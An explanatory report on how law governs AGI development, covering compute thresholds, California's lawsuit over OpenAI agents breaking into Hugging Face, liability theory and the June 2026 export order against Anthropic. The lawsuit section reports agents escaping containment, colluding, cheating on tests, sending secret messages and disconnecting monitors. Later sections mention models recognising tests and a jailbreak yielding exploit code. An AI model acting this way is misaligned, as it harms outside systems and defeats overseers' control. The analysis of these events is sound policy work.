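# Governing AGI by law, and how regulation changes the path to it

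## What laws can apply to AGI, and how a law can change its development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds them. Several large companies are trying to build one or both. A few new AI statutes apply to their work, along with a much larger number of older rules on exports, competition and liability for harm. These laws can affect how soon AGI arrives and what kind of system it is.

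There is no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026), defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and many others proposed a different standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They complained that the meaning of AGI kept shifting as machines mastered new tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. A system could match an educated adult in reasoning, memory and language but fail OpenAI's test because it was too unreliable to do most paid work unsupervised. Kolt cites researchers who think AI already has human-level intelligence, and others who doubt that AGI is feasible or worth pursuing. If a statute applied to "AGI" without defining it, a court would have to decide what the term covers.

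Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time. To train one, developers run a program that adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model predicts text well, then train it further to solve problems and carry out tasks. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP took ten times as much computation as one trained with 10^25.

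As of December 2026, frontier models can work alone on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the time horizon of public models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. On largely software tasks with checkable answers, the time horizon reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models find everyday research harder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and says people remained central to the work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the nonprofit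 evaluator METR found progress at Anthropic on well-specified tests running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Some safety researchers now expect superintelligence within a year or a few years, though others dispute many of their premises.

### Whether any law names AGI

Hardly any law in force contains the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The clearest exception is section 1535 of the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026. It requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials, which must write policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and study whether adversaries are pursuing them. The text, available in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), defines artificial intelligence and "innovation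 ecosystem" but not AGI. The section imposes no duties on companies and expires at the end of 2027. Congress Docket's *119 s 2604* records that the original bill called the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", but Congress later dropped the phrase from the title.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a similar-sounding term, "general-purpose AI model", with a much broader meaning. A model qualifies if it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't compare models with people, so models well short of AGI meet it. Many other lawmakers have left even this broader class undefined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen countries, excluding the United States and China. Fifteen of the twenty binding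 instruments it identifies impose duties without defining the class of AI concerned. Precise definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where they have little legal effect.

### The proxies that laws use

A lawmaker who wants to regulate the most advanced systems therefore needs a proxy for "advanced". Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) takes the view that no single definition of AI is correct for legal purposes, and the choice of definition affects whom a rule covers and how an authority enforces it. Four proxies appear in laws, bills and executive orders, a fifth has so far only been proposed, and all five leave something out.

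Training compute is the best-known trigger for legal duties. Both the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier models, set a threshold of training compute above which duties apply. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and few organisations can afford the largest runs. But a more capable model doesn't always take more compute to train. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, took less pretraining compute than the model before it, because chips were scarce and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year fell below California's threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.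 He added that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic now wants a threshold ten times lower.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, instead of a count of operations. Perplexity would register gains in efficiency that the count leaves out, but not the effects of later training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports a comparison by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that illustrates the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model, with an error of 0.876 against 0.902, but scores lower on Anthropic's index of tested capability, at 137 against 149. A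 limit on perplexity would therefore have restricted the weaker model first. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, shares the objection but still thinks perplexity is worth tracking.

Company revenue is a cruder proxy, but it is easy to verify. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, includes a licensing scheme that requires developers to get an authority's permission first. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the full scheme applies only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. This exempts start-ups and universities, but it would also exempt a small laboratory that found a cheap way to build a dangerous system. A test based on revenue alone would also miss a well-funded company with nothing yet to sell.

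Tested capability is closer to what lawmakers care about. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for designating "covered frontier models", according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). But a model has to exist before it can be tested, and a test covers only the skills its designers thought of. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which Kaplan concedes makes good scores harder to interpret.

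The last proxy is capacity for catastrophic harm. Kolt points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both refer to model conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This wording avoids the question of how intelligent a system is. But someone, usually the developer, must judge the risk beforehand, and harm can build up in small pieces. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European incident rules that found no mechanism for adding together related events that each fall below the threshold, and no duty to report near misses.

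### Five points at which law can act

Whichever proxy it uses, a law can apply at any of five points between the making of a chip and the damage that a finished system does.

| Point of action | What the law controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Supply of chips, cloud computing and data | US export controls on advanced chips |
| Training and research | How a developer builds, tests and secures a model | The EU AI Act's duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models |
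| Release | Whether a developer may offer a model, and to whom | The US export-control order of June 2026 against Anthropic |
| Harm afterwards | Who pays for damage, and what a court orders | California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in |
| Agreements between developers | What competitors may promise one another | Antitrust law, applied to pacts to slow down |

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the chain more finely, into seven kinds of actor from chip designers to end users, and observes that interventions further upstream are less targeted. A limit on chips affects a hospital's research group as well as a weapons programme. A lawsuit can single out one company and one injury, but it comes after the injury, which is little help if the harm is irreversible. Agreements between developers belong in a separate row because the law there applies to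 the agreement itself. An antitrust rule could stop companies from agreeing to restrain themselves, even where no regulator has told them to continue development.

Of these examples, only the EU's AI Act is a statute written for AI. Export control law, antitrust law and most liability rules are much older than frontier models. Older law can be applied without a definition of AI or a vote in a legislature, and breaking it can be expensive. Curl and Rozenshtein recount how the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of photographs from the internet, reached a $50 million settlement over claims under state privacy laws. But older law can fit AI badly. The June 2026 order rested on export rules, under which a user's citizenship matters. AI Central reports that Anthropic had to cut off every customer in the world because it could not check citizenship at scale.

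New statutes can fit AGI better than existing law, but legislators must write them before they know much about the risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a dilemma, because legislating too early may entrench a bad policy while waiting too long may leave the public exposed. California responded with SB 53, which mainly requires information. Developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies get some power to check. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

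Governments have also acted without a clear legal basis. Before the June order, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. The White House had no specific authority to block a release and no stated threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relations with the government.

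### Pace and direction

A single law can change both the pace of AGI development (how soon a capability arrives) and its direction (which kinds of system get built, by whom, and with what safeguards). It may change the direction a good deal while hardly affecting the pace.

The most visible effect of regulation on the pace of AI development is delay. The order against Anthropic kept its Fable 5 model from customers for 19 days. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that later in June the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. Delaying a release does not necessarily delay research, because the developer may keep using the model internally, including to build the next one. This distinction matters much more for AI than for ordinary consumer goods, which do little while unsold.

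Compliance costs affect development more slowly, by diverting money and staff. The effect of uncertainty is harder to predict. A company that cannot tell which models the government will hold back may postpone an investment or rush out a release before the rules harden. Limits on inputs such as chips also affect research. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025 would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, as Transformer reports. The market caused that scarcity, but a legal limit on chips would put the same pressure on developers, who might again respond by getting more out of the chips they have.

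A law can also change how AGI is developed through where it draws the line between what is permitted and what is forbidden. If a duty begins at release, a developer has a reason to keep its strongest models for internal deployment, meaning use only inside the company. If the duty begins with training, the developer has a reason to train outside the law's jurisdiction. The strength of that reason depends on what the rule requires. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply fuller documentation only in Europe. If so, a documentation rule gives the company little reason to move. A rule that required changes to the model would give it more.

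Rules may also favour large firms. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that the lower compute threshold Anthropic wants would burden small developers and so help well-funded laboratories. He puts that threshold at a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish's disclosure casts doubt on that estimate, since most of Anthropic's own 2026 models used far less compute than Sacks supposes leading models need. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. The general concern is still valid, because a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a company with fifty employees than for one with five thousand.

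A law may push developers towards safety work. OpenAI's documented effort on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) rose by 77% between January and September 2026.

### Why an effect needs a counterfactual

Some of the 77% rise may be due to SB 53, which took effect on the first day of the period, but the figure alone isn't enough to determine how much. OpenAI reports that growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident in July, and new hires, public alarm and more capable models may all have contributed. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole rise to the law, and so could easily overstate its effect.

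A law's effect on the pace of AGI development is the difference between when a capability arrives with the law in force and when it would have arrived without it. The second date can't be observed, so it has to be estimated from an earlier trend, from companies or countries the law doesn't cover, or from a model of how research responds to money and chips.

In June 2026, three leading American developers had a flagship model delayed or withdrawn at about the same time. The government was behind the interruptions at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro slipped from June to July because business customers testing it had found problems with its reasoning and coding, according to AI Central. Simply counting the interruptions would therefore overstate the government's effect.

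Small effects are also hard to detect against so steep a trend. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, then 19 days is about a sixth of one doubling. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so even a complete halt to research for 19 days would probably be undetectable. Comparison groups are scarce too, since only a handful of firms work at the frontier and many of the same rules apply to them. The firms also hold the best data, and outsiders may see little of it. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up research there. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Outsiders who want to estimate how fast the company would have moved under different laws have only the remaining evidence to start from.

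## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and liability for harm

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state relied on consumer-protection and nuisance law and asked a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models internally. The suit may reveal evidence that outside evaluators never obtained, since a court can order a company to hand over its records.

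### The break-in at Hugging Face

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 and of a more capable, unreleased model. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and OpenAI had tried to seal them off from the internet. It ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products, according to a complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Evaluators have good reason to leave such filters off to measure a model's full abilities, but doing so made the sealed environment the main protection for everyone outside the test.

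Without instructions from anyone at OpenAI, the agents got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, obtaining confidential data from its servers. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the tests and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) says the agents sent more than 70,000 secret messages. OpenAI did not notice, and a coalition of state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company traced the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

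Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published the main outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been active for two months, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports. The records were too large to read by hand in the time available, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it gave false answers.

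### California's claims

The California Attorney General's Office names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively, removed their safeguards, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

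One claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI was breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. The other claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs any social value it has, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

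Besides the Hugging Face incident, the complaint includes an intrusion into an Australian government health database in June and an attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not necessarily all cyberattacks.

California is seeking injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If the court counted eighty losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is very little for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement, and a million recipients would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant.

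An injunction could affect OpenAI's research more directly. The state wants the company to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees a further benefit in discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

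OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The company had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, while Pusateri says the company briefed Bonta's office several times. No court had ruled on these claims when the state filed the suit.

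### How older law applies to a developer

California chose two of several possible legal theories. Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI under negligence, product liability and computer-crime law, and each theory has a weakness when the defendant is an AI developer.

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused harm that a careful company could have foreseen. The Hugging Face evidence on foreseeability is strong. The state attorneys general cite an earlier agent that left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. The nonprofit's complaint alleges that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. OpenAI had also warned publicly about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. However, using such warnings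 as evidence gives a developer's lawyers a reason to advise publishing fewer of them.

It is harder to say how careful a developer has to be. OpenAI could use Pusateri's point that every major laboratory has the same problem to argue that it met the normal standard of its industry. American courts treat industry custom as evidence but don't always accept it as an excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found two tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, even though few tugs carried them. A court could likewise decide that all the AI laboratories had been careless.

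Causation was fairly simple at Hugging Face because no outsider's decision came between the agents and the damage. It is much harder to establish when a person uses a chatbot and then commits a crime. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a school shooting, arguing that the company could have prevented it by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. A court in such a case must decide what the police would have done with the warning. Negligence law also gives limited help to people who lose only money. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses. Companies that lost sales because an AI agent disabled a shared computer service might face the same obstacle.

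Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines this theory with negligence, alleging both a defective design and a failure to warn. Courts have traditionally treated products as physical objects and hesitated to apply strict liability to words and ideas. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned the design of its app. The European Union's revised product liability directive of 2024 settles the question for its members by counting software as a product.

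Even a broad definition might not cover what happened in July, because product liability applies to those who supply a product, and OpenAI had not supplied its unreleased model to anyone. A developer could therefore face strict liability for a chatbot it sells, but only negligence or nuisance claims for a more dangerous model it keeps for internal use.

Public nuisance fits internal testing better because it concerns the danger to the public and does not require a sale. A state can also ask a court to stop the danger without calculating each victim's losses. But judges disagree about how broadly to apply a doctrine that developed from cases about blocked roads and foul air. California's courts allowed its use against former makers of lead paint, who eventually settled for $305 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected its use against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. OpenAI can argue that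 a few intrusions into particular computer systems did not injure a whole community, and that Bonta is suing over harm that hasn't happened.

Consumer-protection law lets a state act on misleading statements without proving physical damage. But it mainly governs what a company tells people, so a developer that promised nothing about its testing would be harder to sue for deception than one that published a detailed safety policy and broke it. California's statute partly avoids this problem, because a practice that breaks another law also counts as unfair competition.

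Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the nonprofit whose complaint Bot Mutiny describes, is relying on that feature. On 29 September it sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the company violated the state's computer-crime statute. The statute applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes such access. LASST is asking for an injunction but no damages. To show that it was itself injured, the group says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar theory from a doctors' association in 2023. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

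LASST may struggle most to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face reported it. Some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning, but a court cannot simply treat that text as the company's knowledge. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that concepts such as intent were made for human beings and may not suit AI systems, which are not legal persons. LASST also cites a California provision, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". The provision removes that defence, but it doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the access, and a defendant can still argue about causation and foreseeability.

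Criminal prosecutors face the same difficulty and must meet a higher standard of proof. The Florida Attorney General's Office has reported a criminal investigation concerning ChatGPT and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Attorney General James Uthmeier later asked legislators to create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). His request suggests that he considers existing criminal law inadequate.

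### How liability should change a developer's decisions

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is worth taking if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If the precaution would lower the probability of harm but not eliminate it, *P* is the reduction in probability.

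Suppose a developer is deciding whether to delay a test for a month so that its engineers can strengthen the sealed environment. The delay would cost $100 million. The developer has assets of $50 billion, and its shareholders are not liable for its debts. The table compares two dangers using invented figures.

| | Serious accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
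| Probability without the delay | 2% | 0.1% |
| Probability with the delay | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Expected harm that the delay prevents | $150 million | $500 million |
| Expected payment that the delay saves the firm | $150 million | $25 million |

For the serious accident, liability leads a firm that cares only about money to delay the test, because the delay costs $100 million and saves an expected $150 million in damages. This depends on victims being able to sue and win. If they recovered only half their losses on average, the delay would save the firm $75 million, and it would go ahead with the test.

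Delaying the release costs $100 million and cuts the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, which saves society an expected $500 million. But a firm with $50 billion in assets can pay only that much before it goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the rest. The delay therefore reduces the firm's expected liability by only $25 million, a quarter of what the delay costs. In general, a firm considers only the harm or its own assets, whichever is smaller. This firm would need assets of $200 billion before the threat of liability alone justified the delay.

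The legal scholar Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. It affects any business that can do more damage than it can pay for. Advanced AI may be an extreme case, since nobody could collect damages if a loss of control killed most of humanity or destroyed the courts. A developer's executives may still want to avoid a catastrophe because they would suffer from it too, but the threat of damages adds little to that motive. Competition further weakens the incentive to be careful when a company could lose its lead by delaying a month.

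### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe occurs. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, the developer would compensate the victim and also pay punitive damages that reflect the larger danger, even without proof of malice or recklessness. Weil would also treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

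The invented firm shows how this could restore the incentive. The firm could pay at most $50 billion of the $1 trillion in possible harm, leaving $950 billion unpaid. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected unpaid harm is $950 million. Now suppose the same weak containment has a 5% chance of causing a near miss with $10 million in damage, and that the delay would halve this chance too. If every near miss brought punitive damages of $19 billion, the firm would expect to pay 5% of that, or $950 million. The delay would save it half of this, $475 million, on top of the earlier $25 million. The total matches the $500 million in expected catastrophic harm that the delay prevents, so the firm would choose to wait.

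The award in this example is 1,900 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Weil's supporters can point to a 1993 case in which the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But in 2007 the court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and a suit over a near miss would leave out almost all the people a catastrophe would harm. California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Legislatures could change state rules like this one, but not the constitutional limits.

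A court would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the break-in felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Other experts would put the danger far lower. In the example, lowering the assumed probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.01% would cut the punitive award from $19 billion to $1.9 billion. Juries with no reliable way to choose between such figures could reach very different awards.

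The proposal also depends on small failures with the same causes happening before the large one, and on somebody suing over them. Cotra doubts there will be another warning before it is too late. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff after July, but it indicated it would not take legal action, and the chip company Nvidia has since agreed to buy it. LASST isn't asking for damages, and California's penalties are capped by statute. So even this widely publicised near miss has not yet led to a court case suited to Weil's remedy. Very large awards could also encourage developers to hide incidents that they now disclose.

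### Compulsory insurance

Weil also supports requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Developers would pay premiums before any accident, so their current budgets would include some of the future cost of a risky test. An insurer, with its own money at stake, could demand better monitoring, inspect a test environment, or refuse cover until the developer fixed that environment. Insurance would also give victims more money to claim against than the developer's assets alone.

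In the example, the firm needed $200 billion in assets and insurance to pay damages before the delay made financial sense. It has $50 billion, so it would need $150 billion of insurance, with a premium that accurately reflected improvements in its precautions. Private insurers would be reluctant to promise that much to a single company, because they have few past losses from which to calculate a price and an AI failure could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. A legislature could require less insurance, but losses above the lower amount would then add nothing to the firm's incentive to take precautions.

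Insurance can also make developers less careful. If the insurer cannot see how a developer runs its tests, the premium will not rise when the developer takes more risk, and the insurer will pay for most of the resulting damage. Smaller developers may struggle to buy cover, which would favour large ones. California public policy also forbids insurers to pay punitive damages on a defendant's behalf, so legislators would have to change that rule for the insurance to cover Weil's near-miss damages.

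### Whether lawsuits have changed OpenAI's schedule

Lawsuits have probably influenced OpenAI's products. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced parental controls within days. In late September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The lawsuit may not have been the main reason for OpenAI's actions, because Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware were then reviewing its plan to become a for-profit company and could have blocked it.

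No public evidence shows that a lawsuit has delayed a test or a release. OpenAI did slow some research after the Hugging Face attack. On Friday 25 September 2026, it announced a pause in training its most capable models after an agent in a supposedly closed training environment reached a public chatbot. The following Monday, Florida asked a court to halt the development of new models, and LASST sued on Tuesday, so neither filing could have caused the pause. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* describes the pause as the company's own decision. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model that week, citing security concerns.

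The threat of legal action may still have mattered. In August the coalition of states had demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show they were under control, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama had also issued a subpoena, and Florida had filed its original lawsuit in June. By September, OpenAI therefore had both legal and technical reasons to be careful, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered without seeing its internal discussions.

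A court order could have a more visible effect. Florida wants to forbid OpenAI to develop any new model without independent safeguards and approval while its case continues. That would replace a voluntary pause with a form of prior approval. But Tom's Hardware points out that the Florida statute provides for injunctions that apply "throughout the state", and OpenAI works mainly elsewhere. California has a stronger position because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. If Bonta wins the order he wants, OpenAI will have to secure and monitor its tests before it continues them, and the length of any delay will depend largely on how difficult that is.

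## The export-control order against Anthropic and government review of new models

In June 2026 the US government took two of the world's most capable AI models off the market within hours, without going to court or using a new statute. The Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what people may send abroad, against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that promised a voluntary review of new models. By the end of the month, OpenAI was also waiting for government clearance before a full launch.

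### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework that uses it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

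The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft allowed the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the public may still wait longer than 30 days, because general release usually comes after release to trusted partners. The order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long partners may have exclusive access to a model.

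Section 3(c) of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws and provides that nobody can enforce the order in court. Anthropic therefore could not have relied on the disclaimer when the Commerce Department used a different power ten days later.

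### From the letter to restored access

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was open only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

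The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Wilful breaches of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

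The two sides disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the tests. The Commerce Department did not publish its letter, and Anthropic says officials at first gave it only verbal evidence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration complained that the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning.

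On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and allowed their foreign employees and Anthropic's to use it too. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Four days later he withdrew all the controls in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, and customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days.

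By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research.

OpenAI had meanwhile launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, whose names it had given the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said officials had asked for it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI did not want such a process to become the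 "long-term default".

### How using a model became an export

American export rules normally rely on published lists of products, software and technical knowledge that sellers need a licence to send to certain countries. In an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that particular transactions need a licence even though the published rules do not require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

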